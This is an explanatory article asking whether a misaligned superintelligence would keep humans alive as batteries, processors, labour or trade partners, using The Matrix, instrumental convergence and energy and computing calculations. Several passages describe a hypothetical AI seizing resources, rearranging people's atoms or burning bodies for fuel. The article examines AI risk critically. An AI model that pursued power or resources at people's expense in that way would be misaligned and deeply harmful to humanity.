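# Would an AI have any use for humans? The human battery and other human-as-resource scenarios

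## The human battery and the question behind it

The human battery is the premise of *The Matrix*, a 1999 science fiction film by Lana and Lilly Wachowski in which intelligent machines rule the Earth and farm people for energy. It is the most familiar of several scenarios in which an artificial intelligence (AI) keeps humans alive because they are useful to it. Other writers have proposed that an AI could use humans for computation, labour, trade or information, or as a reserve in case the machines fail.

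These scenarios bear on the serious question of whether a misaligned superintelligence would have any reason to keep people alive. Researchers who study AI risk worry about misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals are not the ones its makers intended and do not include human welfare. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. An AI that was both would not keep people alive out of kindness, so it would need some other reason to do so.

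### The scene in the film

In Syfy's account of the plot, the sun was blocked out during a global war, centuries before the story begins, in an attempt to deprive the machines of energy. The machines now get their energy from human prisoners. They keep the bodies in pods and feed the minds a shared simulation of ordinary life, so hardly anyone notices. Morpheus, who leads a crew of escaped humans, tells the newly freed Neo that a human body produces more "bioelectricity" than a 120-volt battery and more than 25,000 British thermal units of heat. "Combined with a form of fusion", he says, this gave the machines all the energy they would ever need. He then holds up a battery to show Neo what humans have become. Library of Social Science's *The Matrix (1999)*, a transcript of the scene, adds that humans grow in endless fields and that the machines liquefy the dead to feed the living.

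Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, collects the standard objections to the human battery. A body returns only part of the energy in its food, cows would serve the same purpose, eat grass and not rebel, and machines that already have fusion need neither humans nor cows. He also repeats a persistent rumour that the captives were originally meant to be processors, until someone decided that filmgoers would not understand the idea.

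Wheeler then tries to fix the plot. In the third film, a character explains that the machines delete any program without a purpose. Wheeler supposes that this law would have applied to the defeated humans too, and that machines who sympathised with them needed a legal way to spare them. In his account, giving every human a job as a generator, even a poor one, satisfied the law and prevented a civil war among the machines. This explanation is consistent, but it makes energy a pretext and depends on some of the machines already wanting humans to live.

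### How writers on AI risk treat it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, complained years ago that when he talked about advanced AI, people brought up *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. He objected that a film is not evidence. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules has picked one very detailed future out of an enormous number, with no reason to pick it except the film.

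A remark by Yudkowsky may have added to the confusion. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, quotes his line that an AI need neither hate nor love you, since you are made of atoms "which it can use for something else". He meant that an AI could use the material in people's bodies, which would kill them, but the line is easy to misremember as a claim that AI would draw its power from living people.

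Nate Soares and Yudkowsky respond to the film in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call the pods a mistake because machines would have more efficient ways to generate heat and electricity. This objection would hold even if a human body did yield a little surplus power.

### Means, ends and resources

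Something has instrumental value to an agent when it is a means to something else the agent wants. Filling in a tax return has instrumental value for a person who does it to stay out of trouble and would stop if the tax office closed. Something has final value when the agent values it for its own sake, as a person may value an evening with an old friend. A misaligned AI of the kind described above places no final value on human welfare, so any reason it has to keep people must be instrumental, and it lasts only as long as people remain a good means to whatever the AI wants.

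The tax return comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, where it illustrates an aim that people in modern societies share almost regardless of what else they want. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that intelligent agents have common aims too. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that many of them will probably pursue certain things, including resources, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. An AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi can calculate more of them with more computers, which take matter and energy to build and run. It can put whatever is left over into backups and defences. Even an AI with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking that it had made 32, so long as this didn't get in the way of something it wanted more. Bostrom thinks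 distance would not limit an AI much once self-replicating probes exist, because a single successful launch would open up a large part of the universe. He describes humans as possible threats and adds in a footnote that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

Philosophers have since questioned whether an AI would pursue something just because it is useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe works only if agents want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He finds no good argument that such agents are likely. The known cases of agents learning the wrong goals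 in training, such as a game-playing agent that learned to hoard keys and ignore the chests they opened, are far less extreme. The objection is a good one, but it mostly concerns whether anyone will build an AI with no regard for people, and less what such an AI would do.

Tarsney (2025) studied the second matter in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using a formal model of agents with random goals. He concludes that the convergence claim has "at least an element of truth" but may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing its final goals. Prediction is easier for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence might have that chance, but an AI of more ordinary ability would not, so Bostrom's thesis is a weaker guide to its behavior.

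### Three tests for any proposed use

If an AI wants resources and is indifferent to people, then keeping people is a matter of accounting. Every proposed use has to pass three tests:

1. **Supply.** Does a human provide anything the AI wants?
2. **Upkeep.** Is it worth more than everything the AI must spend to keep that human alive and working, including food, land, energy and supervision? What remains after upkeep is the human's net output.
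3. **Alternatives.** Could something else do the job better, or could the AI put the same resources to a better use? The value of the best other use is the opportunity cost.

A draught horse on an American farm in 1915 shows how they work. It supplied labour by pulling a plough, but its upkeep was heavy. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a 2001 study by the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode, reports that farm draught animals ate the output of roughly 22 percent of all harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. It puts the land used for feed, including feed for animals in cities and mines, at about 93 million acres at its peak in 1915. Farmers accepted this upkeep because they needed the animals to work the rest of the land.

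The tractor then gave farmers an alternative to the horse. Horses were as strong as before and ate no more, but tractors needed no oats, so the land under oats could grow something to sell. The change was slow. Olmstead and Rhode describe a long intermediate stage in which horses and tractors worked on the same farm, largely because early tractors were limited. A horse could fail the test of alternatives for one job and pass it for another, and the result for each job depended on the year.

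The tests also affect one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey cites the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of working horses in Britain, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. Clark observed that every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. A better alternative lowers the price of the horse's work until it no longer covers the horse's upkeep. Some people still keep horses because they like them, but that is final value, which falls outside all three tests.

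A human needs about 100 watts to live, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Soares and Yudkowsky agree that this would be very little power to an entity that could harvest stars. They argue that the AI would still spare it only if it preferred human survival, or something that follows from it, to everything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. Similarly, most people don't feed the nearest anthill, even though they could easily afford to.

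### The search for something irreplaceable

In 2012 Kaj Sotala asked readers of an online forum to help him find sources for a survey he was drafting, which he later published with Roman Yampolskiy. The sources were for a category called "They Will Need Us", which covered claims that AI is no big risk because it will always need something humans have and will therefore preserve them. Sotala was sure he had heard the claim many times, but he had hardly any examples. One was from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that machines will need people to help them reproduce. Another possible example was from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can equal the human mind. A reader replied that even if Lucas were right, this would give an AI little reason to keep humans around.

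Sotala wanted arguments that an AI which destroyed humanity would lose something "essentially irreplaceable". He distinguished this from the claim that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them, for which he already had plenty of sources. That claim usually rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from exchange even when one of them is better at producing everything. If humans supply something irreplaceable, the AI has to maintain them or go without it. If they are merely worth trading with, substitutes exist, and people keep their place only while their price is competitive, which can change as it did for the horses.

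Readers suggested that an AI might keep humans as objects of study, or as a backup that could rebuild a technological civilisation. Others doubted that being needed would keep humans safe, since an AI might need them and still mistreat or kill them. In the finished survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy grouped the reasons people give for doing nothing about AI risk under three headings: AI is too distant, the risk is small, and human extinction would not matter. The lack of a heading for "They Will Need Us" suggests that people make the claim in conversation far more often than they defend it in print, though it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

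### Three positions

Some people expect humans to stay useful. Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* presents the view of Gregory Stock, a writer on technology and evolution, that a future AI would have no need to rid the world of people because they are so useful to it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, compares humanity to bees. Human activity puts bees at some risk, but people who understand that bees pollinate have a reason to look after them. The comparison depends on the claim that the service is "not trivial to replace". Pollination is hard to replace with present human technology, but a superintelligence would presumably have better technology.

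Others think people will be useful for a time. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that depending on human workers would limit how fast an AI could improve its own hardware, so a rapid takeoff requires automating much of hardware manufacturing. They add that this automation may already exist by the time anyone builds a human-level AI. On this view, humans are like horses when farms used both horses and tractors, and the disagreement is about how long humans will remain useful.

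Soares and Yudkowsky hold that a superintelligence would have almost no use for people. They imagine an AI that cares about symmetry. It could get more symmetry by rearranging people's atoms into more symmetrical things, or into factories that turn out symmetrical objects faster, than by keeping people for their symmetrical bodies and the car wheels they make. Even if its idea of symmetry favoured the human form, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies with few resources, much as farmers breed and house hens for eggs. The people living now would still lose out. Soares and Yudkowsky think the same goes for an AI that values truth or beauty, though those pleasant words make it harder to see that humans aren't the best way to satisfy its values.

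*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* adds some evidence from existing systems. A human and a chess program together play better than a human alone but worse than the program alone, and doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. The paper also argues that a superintelligence would not need human input for variety, because it could design AI minds far more diverse than humans and cheaper to run.

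The symmetry argument is persuasive about a superintelligence that can build whatever physics permits. The evidence from chess and medicine supports less than it is meant to, because both are cases of judgement and neither shows whether machines could do physical work such as mining copper or replacing a burnt-out transformer. The best possible arrangement may also not be available yet. An AI that still runs on a power grid maintained by people has to choose among the options that exist at the time, and for some jobs the only option may be a human.

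## Humans as a source of energy

Energy is the easiest of the proposed uses to check, because food, heat and electricity can all be measured in the same units. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 megajoules, which averages about 97 watts, roughly the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. The machines in *The Matrix* would have to supply that much to each captive in food alone, and they would need more energy for the pods, pumps, guards and simulation.

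### Where the food goes

An adult whose weight is steady gives off as much energy as they take in, nearly all of it as heat. *Combatting type 2 diabetes by turning up the heat*, a paper on human metabolism, calls heat production the gold standard for measuring a resting person's energy use. The only other outlet is external work, such as turning the pedals of a bicycle. The heart's work also ends up as heat, through friction in the blood vessels, so *Continuous Monitoring of Entropy Production and Entropy Flow in Humans Exercising*, which measured cyclists inside a whole-body calorimeter, counts it as heat. A person lying in a pod does no external work, so the machines can collect only heat.

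Estimates of the body's energy use vary a little. Starner and Paradiso's *Human Generated Power for Mobile Electronics* (2004), a study of ways to run portable devices from their users' bodies, lists 81 watts for a sleeping person, 93 for one lying quietly, 116 for one sitting and 1,630 for one sprinting. Syfy estimates 56 kcal an hour, or 65 watts, for a 185-pound person at rest. The round figure of 100 watts is therefore slightly high for a captive.

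Morpheus's figure is much higher. A British thermal unit (BTU) is about 1,055 joules, so 25,000 of them make 26.4 MJ. He doesn't say how long the body takes to produce this heat, which matters because, as Wheeler points out, a BTU measures energy, not power. Over a day, the output would be about 305 watts, three times that of a resting person, and the captive would have to eat 6,300 kcal a day to sustain it. Wheeler quotes the writer Kevin Carr's estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 BTU a day, or about 73 to 122 watts, which agrees with the other sources. Morpheus would be about right if he meant three days. His comparison with a 120-volt battery can't be checked, since voltage alone does not determine how much energy a battery holds or how fast it can deliver it.

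### Why body heat is poor fuel

So far the captives seem to break even, with about 100 watts going in as food and 100 watts coming out as heat. The trouble is that machines need electricity or motion, and only part of any supply of heat can become either. An engine gets work out of heat by letting it flow from something hot to something cold. The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in the 1820s that the two temperatures set a limit on the share of the heat that any engine can turn into work:

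maximum share = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

Both temperatures are in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. A body at 37 °C is at 310 K and a room at 20 °C is at 293 K, so the limit is 17 ÷ 310, or about 5.5 percent. A perfect engine would get about 5 watts of work from 100 watts of body heat, and the other 95 watts would warm the room. The steam in a coal-fired power station may be at 550 °C, so the station's limit is about 64 percent.

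Starner and Paradiso did the same calculation for a sitting person and got 3.7 to 6.4 watts, depending on room temperature. They then subtracted the quarter of body heat lost through evaporation from the skin and lungs, which lowered the range to 2.8–4.8 watts. To collect even that much, a device would have to cover the wearer like a wetsuit. It would also cool the skin, and the body restricts blood flow to cold skin, so less heat would reach the device. The thermoelectric generators of the time fell far below Carnot's limit, turning 0.2 to 0.8 percent of the heat into electricity at temperature differences of 5 to 20 °C, or less than one watt per captive.

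The efficiency limit might be lower in a pod than in an office. Dedoimedo (2026), a personal website that works through the film's numbers, notes that a naked person at rest is comfortable at about 27 °C. If the pod stays that warm and the engine works between the body and the air around it, the temperature difference is only 10 degrees and the limit falls to 3.2 percent. A world without sunlight might be very cold, however, and if the engine released its waste heat outdoors at −40 °C, the limit would rise to about 25 percent. That is the best physical case for the pods, but the cold would also make a power station more efficient and the captives' food harder to grow.

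A machine could also collect energy from breathing, blood pressure and walking. Starner and Paradiso estimate that a device could recover 0.40 watts from a person's breath and 0.37 watts from blood pressure, though a turbine in the bloodstream would put a possibly dangerous load on the heart. Walking would yield more, at 5.0 to 8.3 watts from the fall of the heels, but this source would not be available from people kept in pods. None of this is extra energy, because the same food fuels the breathing, the pulse and the steps.

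Muscle converts energy more efficiently than any engine running on body heat. Wheeler gives the body an efficiency of about 25 percent, which fits working muscles but not a body at rest. Machines would therefore get more power from humans by waking them and having them pedal exercise bicycles than by collecting their body heat. Even then, the machines would recover at most about a quarter of the energy in the food, and in practice less, because the cyclists also need food for the hours they rest.

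### Eight billion captives

A source of energy can be useful even if it is inefficient. Dedoimedo mentions the Hadley cell, the circulation of air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, which turns only 2.6 percent of its heat into motion and still produces 198 terawatts. The sun supplies that heat without any effort from the machines, whereas body heat comes from food, which they must find or grow and could use in some other way.

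The table compares what the machines could get from the 800 gigawatts (GW) of food that eight billion people need.

| What the machines do with 800 GW of food | Power they get |
|---|---|
| Feed it to people and run a perfect engine on their heat, with surroundings at 20 °C | 44 GW at most |
| Feed it to people and use thermoelectric generators like those Starner and Paradiso describe | 1.6 to 6.4 GW |
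| Burn it in a power station that is 40 percent efficient | 320 GW |

An ordinary power station would therefore get more than seven times as much energy from the food as perfect engines attached to every person on Earth. The result does not depend much on the 40 percent efficiency figure. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026) reports that burning fossil fuels loses roughly two-thirds of their energy. Even if the machines lost two-thirds of the food's energy, they would get about 267 GW, six times the output of the pods, without needing to build any pods.

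Dedoimedo compares the captives with nuclear reactors. It assumes ten billion people, who give off one terawatt of heat, and calculates that about 650 large reactors would match them. This greatly overstates the power the captives could supply, because it compares their heat with the reactors' electricity. One terawatt of body heat could yield at most 55 GW of electricity, which about 35 large reactors could supply. The site counts 430 reactors running worldwide in 2025, so the machines could replace all ten billion captives by adding less than a tenth to the existing fleet.

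Growing the food makes the comparison worse. Mètode, a popular science magazine, points out that humans cannot live on sunlight or minerals and have to eat other organisms, with a loss of energy at every step. As a rough example, a good wheat field might yield 8 tonnes of grain per hectare in a year, or about 11 MJ of food per square metre. Each square metre receives some 4,000 MJ of sunlight in that time, so the grain captures about 0.3 percent of it. Starner and Paradiso put the efficiency of ordinary silicon solar panels below 20 percent in 2004, and panels have improved since then. At a modest 15 percent, a square metre of panel would deliver 600 MJ of electricity a year. If people ate the grain instead and a perfect engine ran on their body heat, the same square metre would deliver about 0.6 MJ. The panel delivers about a thousand times as much, which supports Mètode's advice that the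 machines use solar panels instead.

### Feeding the dead to the living

In the film, the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. Brotherton (2009), an astronomer who also writes science fiction, explained why this cannot work. If the population stays level, each person can eat only one other person in a lifetime, which he estimated at about 100 pounds of meat. That would not last long even on a starvation diet.

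The archaeologist Cole (2017) gives better figures for the energy in a human body in *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*. To investigate whether prehistoric cannibals ate people for nutrition, he used chemical analyses of four men's bodies to calculate the calories in an average one. A 66 kg man contains 143,771 kcal if every part is eaten, including bones and teeth, but only 32,376 kcal of that is in the muscles.

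At 2,000 kcal a day, the whole body would feed one person for 72 days. Someone who lives to 70 eats about 51 million kcal, so the single body that Brotherton allows would cover less than 0.3 percent of that, and the machines would need another source of food for the rest.

They could kill captives early to make up the difference, but they would then run out. Each survivor would need about five bodies a year, so the population would halve every 50 days. Starting from eight billion, it would be down to one person in about four and a half years. Cole quotes Garn and Block (1970), who looked mainly at protein and reached a similar conclusion. They calculated that a group of 60 people who ate one person a week would get only 9 grams of protein each per day, and doubted the value of cannibalism unless a group could "consume its own number in a year".

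Recycling the captives' bodies perfectly would not help either, because the energy they give off as heat throughout their lives is no longer in their bodies when they die. As Brotherton says, the heat is released "and then it's gone". This constant loss also makes a human a bad battery in the strict sense of a device that stores energy.

### Burning the bodies

Instead of keeping people alive in pods, an AI could burn them for the chemical energy in their bodies. In one respect this is a fairer test of humans as an energy source, because the AI could use people who are already alive rather than growing new ones. Nobody would raise humans for fuel, since an adult body contains only around 1 percent of the food energy that the person ate while growing up.

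Cole's total for one body is about 600 MJ, or 167 kilowatt-hours. Evaporating the body's roughly 40 kg of water takes around 100 MJ, but a furnace gets roughly 90 MJ more out of the protein and fat than digestion does. These corrections nearly cancel, so 600 MJ is a reasonable estimate for a man of that weight.

Eight billion such bodies would contain about 4.8 exajoules (EJ), or 4.8 billion billion joules. The real total would be smaller, since many people are children and most adult women weigh less than Cole's average man. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 EJ. Burning everyone would therefore cover less than three days of present consumption. Carbon Brief reports that supply grew by 10 EJ between 2024 and 2025, about twice the energy in everyone's bodies.

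A human body contains about 9 MJ of energy per kilogram. Dedoimedo gives about 45 MJ for liquid carbon-based fuels and between 30 and 80 million MJ for nuclear fission. An AI that urgently needed fuel in its first few days might disregard these differences, but it would have to collect and dry the bodies, and could do this only once, while coal is already piled next to power stations.

In *How might a misaligned Artificial Superintelligence break up a human being*, Caruso (2024) asked an online forum for a mechanism, allowed by known physics, that would turn a human being into usable electromagnetic energy. One reader suggested the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to release energy from food. The cycle is part of ordinary metabolism, so it adds nothing to the energy budget above. Another reader, titotal, thought Caruso had confused *The Matrix* with the line about atoms.

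By Einstein's formula E = mc², the mass of one 66 kg person is equivalent to about 5.9 EJ, more than the chemical energy in all human bodies combined. Nobody knows a practical way to convert ordinary matter completely into energy. An AI that discovered one would get the same amount from 66 kg of gravel, so it would still have no reason to prefer people.

### Attempts to repair the film

Since the battery fails on every count, fans and critics have looked for something that would make the plot work. The film itself offers fusion, though Brotherton suspects that Morpheus's phrase "a form of fusion" was added after someone noticed that the humans could not power themselves. Fusion would supply the energy in the food, but the standard objection still holds: machines with fusion don't need humans. If fusion powered lamps over indoor crops, and 1 percent of the electricity ended up as food, the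 machines would need 80 terawatts to feed eight billion people. That is more than four times the world's present energy supply, and the machines would get back at most 44 gigawatts.

Blocking the sun rules out solar panels, which makes it a better excuse for using humans, but crops need sunlight too. *Re: Matrix*, an early reply on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, points out that all human body heat is "recycled solar energy to begin with". Without the sun, the machines must either grow food with another power source, which they could use directly, or feed humans stored food, which they could burn. Syfy adds that the machines could have built towers tall enough to reach above the dark cloud or turned to nuclear power. Losing the sun makes energy scarcer, which gives the machines less reason to pass it through humans first.

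The same mailing-list reply offers an explanation that comes closer, though its writer admits it isn't very good. Perhaps hybrids of humans and AIs designed the pods before the war, and each pod has a magic power source that works only to support the person inside. The machines cannot understand or redirect it. Humans would then be useful as a source of energy, because the machines would spend no energy on food, no other device could draw on the supply, and a few watts of work from each body would be a gain. The explanation needs magic because it has to create energy that only a living person can release, whereas any real food that a human can digest will also burn.

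A more drastic defence of the human battery is to reject the physics. jarofghosts (2013) posted a copy of a parody, under the title *The Matrix*, in which Neo tells Morpheus that burning the food would be more efficient than feeding it to people. When Morpheus asks where he learned about thermodynamics, Neo realises that he went to school inside the simulation, where the machines could have taught him anything. No calculation can refute this defence, because every measurement used would come from the simulation. For the same reason, the defence has no bearing on what an AI would do with people in a universe where the measurements are real.

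Wheeler accepts the physics and looks for a different motive. In his explanation, the machines' law requires everything to have a purpose, and every living human can serve as a power source because the job needs no skill. The pods also serve as a prison that hardly anyone tries to leave. He suggests that the machines adopted the pods during the war, when the dark sky had left them short of power, and kept them afterwards because the arrangement suited both the machines that feared humans and those that liked them. The wartime shortage is the weak part of the explanation, since burning the captives' food would have relieved it faster. The rest does not depend on humans producing surplus energy, and Wheeler compares the arrangement to the legal fictions that human courts use to reach a result they want.

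The humans could produce one watt, or use more energy than they produced, as long as the law still counted this as a job. Syfy mentions a similar idea, in which the machines obey something like Asimov's laws of robotics and feel bound to protect humanity as a whole. An AI that was indifferent to people would have no such law, or allies among other AIs, unless someone had built them in. Syfy also suggests that the machines wanted the captives' brains for computing, which they could not get by burning the same food.

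## Human brains as computing hardware

A popular fix for the plot of *The Matrix* is for the machines to use their human captives as computer processors instead of batteries. In *Why do the machines need humans?*, the screenwriter John August (2009) proposed that people serve as "organic CPUs". In his new line, Morpheus concedes that the brain is slow and imperfect, but says it can imagine and create in ways that silicon can't, so the machines need people to evolve.

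Many fans believe that the Wachowskis had this idea first and that the studio made them drop it.

### The disputed early script

The evidence for that belief is thin. Game Rant, an entertainment site, reports that the Wachowskis have said they planned for the machines to turn humanity into a neural network, but it doesn't say where or when they said so. Both Game Rant and Wheeler treat the usual explanation, that the studio thought audiences would be confused, as a rumour. Neither cites a draft or an interview.

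The script certainly changed. WhatCulture, another entertainment site, counts 14 drafts over five and a half years. SlashFilm's *The Meaning Of The Matrix Was Much More Direct In Early Drafts* quotes Keanu Reeves, who played Neo, recalling a draft in which a character's sex inside the simulation differed from her sex outside it. Reeves thought the studio "wasn't ready for that version". Game Rant doubts the rumour because the studio had accepted a transgender allegory, which it considers harder to grasp than a neural network. But Reeves's account suggests that the studio would not accept every version of that allegory.

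A second SlashFilm article, *The Wachowskis' Pitch For The Matrix*, includes a recollection that nobody who read the script understood it. Those readers were puzzled by how a man sitting in a room could really be living in a machine, an idea the film kept. The rumour is therefore plausible, but no witness comparable to Reeves supports it.

The Wachowskis had chances to mention processors later. In a 1999 online chat with fans, excerpted by a blogger in *Q&A RELOADED* (2003), they explained the liquefied dead as "a statement on recycling" and said they did only a little rewriting during filming. The excerpts don't mention processors, but the change could have come before filming began. In the 2021 sequel, *The Matrix Resurrections*, people are still a power source. Matrix Resolutions, a fan site, describes a villain who torments Neo and his lover Trinity to increase their output. That isn't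 decisive either, since a sequel has to fit the films before it.

The best evidence in print is "Goliath", a short story by Neil Gaiman. He wrote it for the film's official website after reading the script, according to *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*, a post on an academic's blog. The narrator comes to believe that people are "central processing units or just cheap memory chips" in a computer the size of the world. Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics*, a summary of the illustrated version, suggests that this could be what the Wachowskis originally had in mind. That is possible if Gaiman took the idea from the script, but he could also have noticed the problem with batteries and fixed it himself, as August did ten years later.

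"Goliath" also gives the fullest picture of how such a computer might work. Aliens bomb the Earth and kill 200,000 people whom the machines had wired in parallel, and the simulation stops until a backup group takes over. The machines then run everyone faster while they look for a defence, so that ten years pass for the narrator in 37 minutes, a speed-up of about 140,000 times. Living neurons cannot run that fast, because they rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second.

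### Operations per joule

The serious case for using brains as hardware is their energy efficiency. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts and does things that, until recently, no computer could do with any amount of power. To compare a brain with a chip, researchers estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to match it. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

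The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the part of the nervous system he thought engineers understood best. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he judged that a program would need about a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work. A whole brain is some 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that it would need 10¹⁴. Bostrom, also in 1998, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got around 10¹⁷ operations a second. Ten years later, he and Anders Sandberg studied what it would take to copy a brain in software and estimated that simulating every neuron's firing would need 10¹⁸. They thought that a more detailed simulation that included the brain's chemistry would need far more.

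*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the most thorough estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, one of which estimates the computation needed to reproduce the brain's mechanisms. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second, and if a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the work, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, though the right software might be very hard to write.

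Nvidia's B200, one of the main AI chips in service in 2026, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and draws about 1,000 watts. That is 2.25 × 10¹² operations per joule, or half as many once the rest of the server and the cooling are included. At 4-bit precision, which is enough for some AI work, the chip can do about four times as many.

A fair comparison must also count the body that supports the brain. Together they use about 100 watts, which has to be supplied as food. Based on the earlier figures for wheat and solar panels, the land needed to feed one person could instead supply about 5,500 watts of electricity.

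| Estimate of the brain's capacity | Operations per joule, brain alone (20 W) | Whole body (100 W) | Electricity forgone (5,500 W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Moravec) | 5 × 10¹² | 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

On Carlsmith's estimate, a brain by itself is about 22 times as efficient as the chip by itself, and a whole person is about nine times as efficient as a chip with its server and cooling. Once the land is counted, the chip is six times as efficient as the person. On Moravec's estimate, a person is roughly as efficient as the chip before the land is counted and one-sixtieth as efficient afterwards. Only the highest estimate leaves people ahead in every comparison, by a factor of at least 160.

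Another strength of the case is that the brains already exist. If each is worth 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, eight billion people amount to more than three billion B200s, far more than anyone has built. An AI that was short of chips but had plenty of food might have more use for people than one that was planning a new power grid.

### Why the capacity is hard to use

All of these estimates measure how large a computer would have to be to replace a brain, not how much computing a brain can do for somebody else, which is far less. Multiplying a pair of ten-digit numbers is one floating-point operation. A person with pencil and paper might need three minutes to do it, and their body would use 18,000 joules in that time. The chip and its server could perform about 2 × 10¹⁶ such operations with the same energy.

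The brain does so badly because nobody can load a program into it. A chip can run a language model one minute and a weather forecast the next. A brain's abilities are stored in the strengths of its 10¹⁴ or more synapses, which change slowly through experience, and nobody knows how to set them individually. The machines in the film would therefore have to give their captives work that brains already do well, such as recognising faces or following a conversation.

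People have worked as processors in this way. From 2007, reCAPTCHA showed website visitors scanned words that text-recognition software had failed to read, and used their answers to digitise old books and newspapers. Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2008 that visitors had transcribed more than 440 million words in a year, with over 99 percent accuracy. This use of human brains required almost no upkeep, because the visitors supported themselves. It didn't last, as by 2014 Google researchers had software that could read the hardest of these puzzles with 99.8 percent accuracy.

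August's version, in which machines lack imagination, would give people more lasting work. But a superintelligence would also be better than people at invention, and it would have its own software for anything a brain could do for it. Brains could still help if it ran out of chips to run that software, but it would have to get the tasks into people's heads and the results back out.

People produce information slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, manages 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for people memorising cards, solving Rubik's cubes and playing video games, although the senses take in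 roughly a billion bits a second.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski disputed the figure in a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). They objected that it counts deliberate choices but ignores the constant fine control of muscles, which people manage without noticing. Other methods also give higher numbers for deliberate activity. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages and found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second in all of them.

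Although the dispute matters a good deal to neuroscience, it makes very little difference here, because at either rate all of humanity produces less data than the 400 gigabits a second that a single fast link in a modern data centre carries. At 10 bits a second per person, the total is 80 gigabits a second, and at 39 bits it is 312.

Slow output can still be valuable. A mathematician may think for a year and then deliver one bit of information, that a conjecture is false. But the low output rate rules out work in which processors must constantly exchange results, such as running a large AI model across many chips. People could still do work that takes a short question, a lot of thought and a short answer, but for that the AI would need people who think better than it does.

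In the film, a plug in the back of the head bypasses the muscles. Real implants are far less capable. Neuralink's implant, which lets paralysed people control computers by thought, has 1,024 electrodes, while a brain has about 86 billion neurons. Better implants would let machines read a brain faster, but they would not make it programmable. An AI that could rewire brains synapse by synapse could probably make them programmable, but with that much control over matter it could presumably also build something better than a brain. Physics leaves plenty of room for improvement. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so the brain's 20 watts could power nearly 10²² erasures a second.

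Human brains are also slow to replace. A person takes about two decades to grow up and eats roughly 17,000 kilowatt-hours of food in that time, as much energy as a B200 uses in two years of constant work. Adults sleep for a third of the day. The worst drawback for an AI is that each new person has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas a trained model can be loaded onto a new chip within minutes.

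### Computers made of cultured neurons

Several laboratories are trying to get the efficiency of neurons without using a whole person. They grow human neurons from stem cells and connect them to electrodes that can stimulate the cells and record their activity.

The best-known experiment comes from Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues there described DishBrain, a flat layer of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons that played the video game Pong. Pulses at certain electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells, and activity in other parts of the dish moved the paddle. The cells received a short, regular signal after a hit and four seconds of random stimulation after a miss. The rallies grew longer within five minutes of play. The researchers proposed that neurons change their behaviour to make their input more predictable. They also described the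 dish as showing "sentience", and Fuat Balcı and colleagues published a protest the following year.

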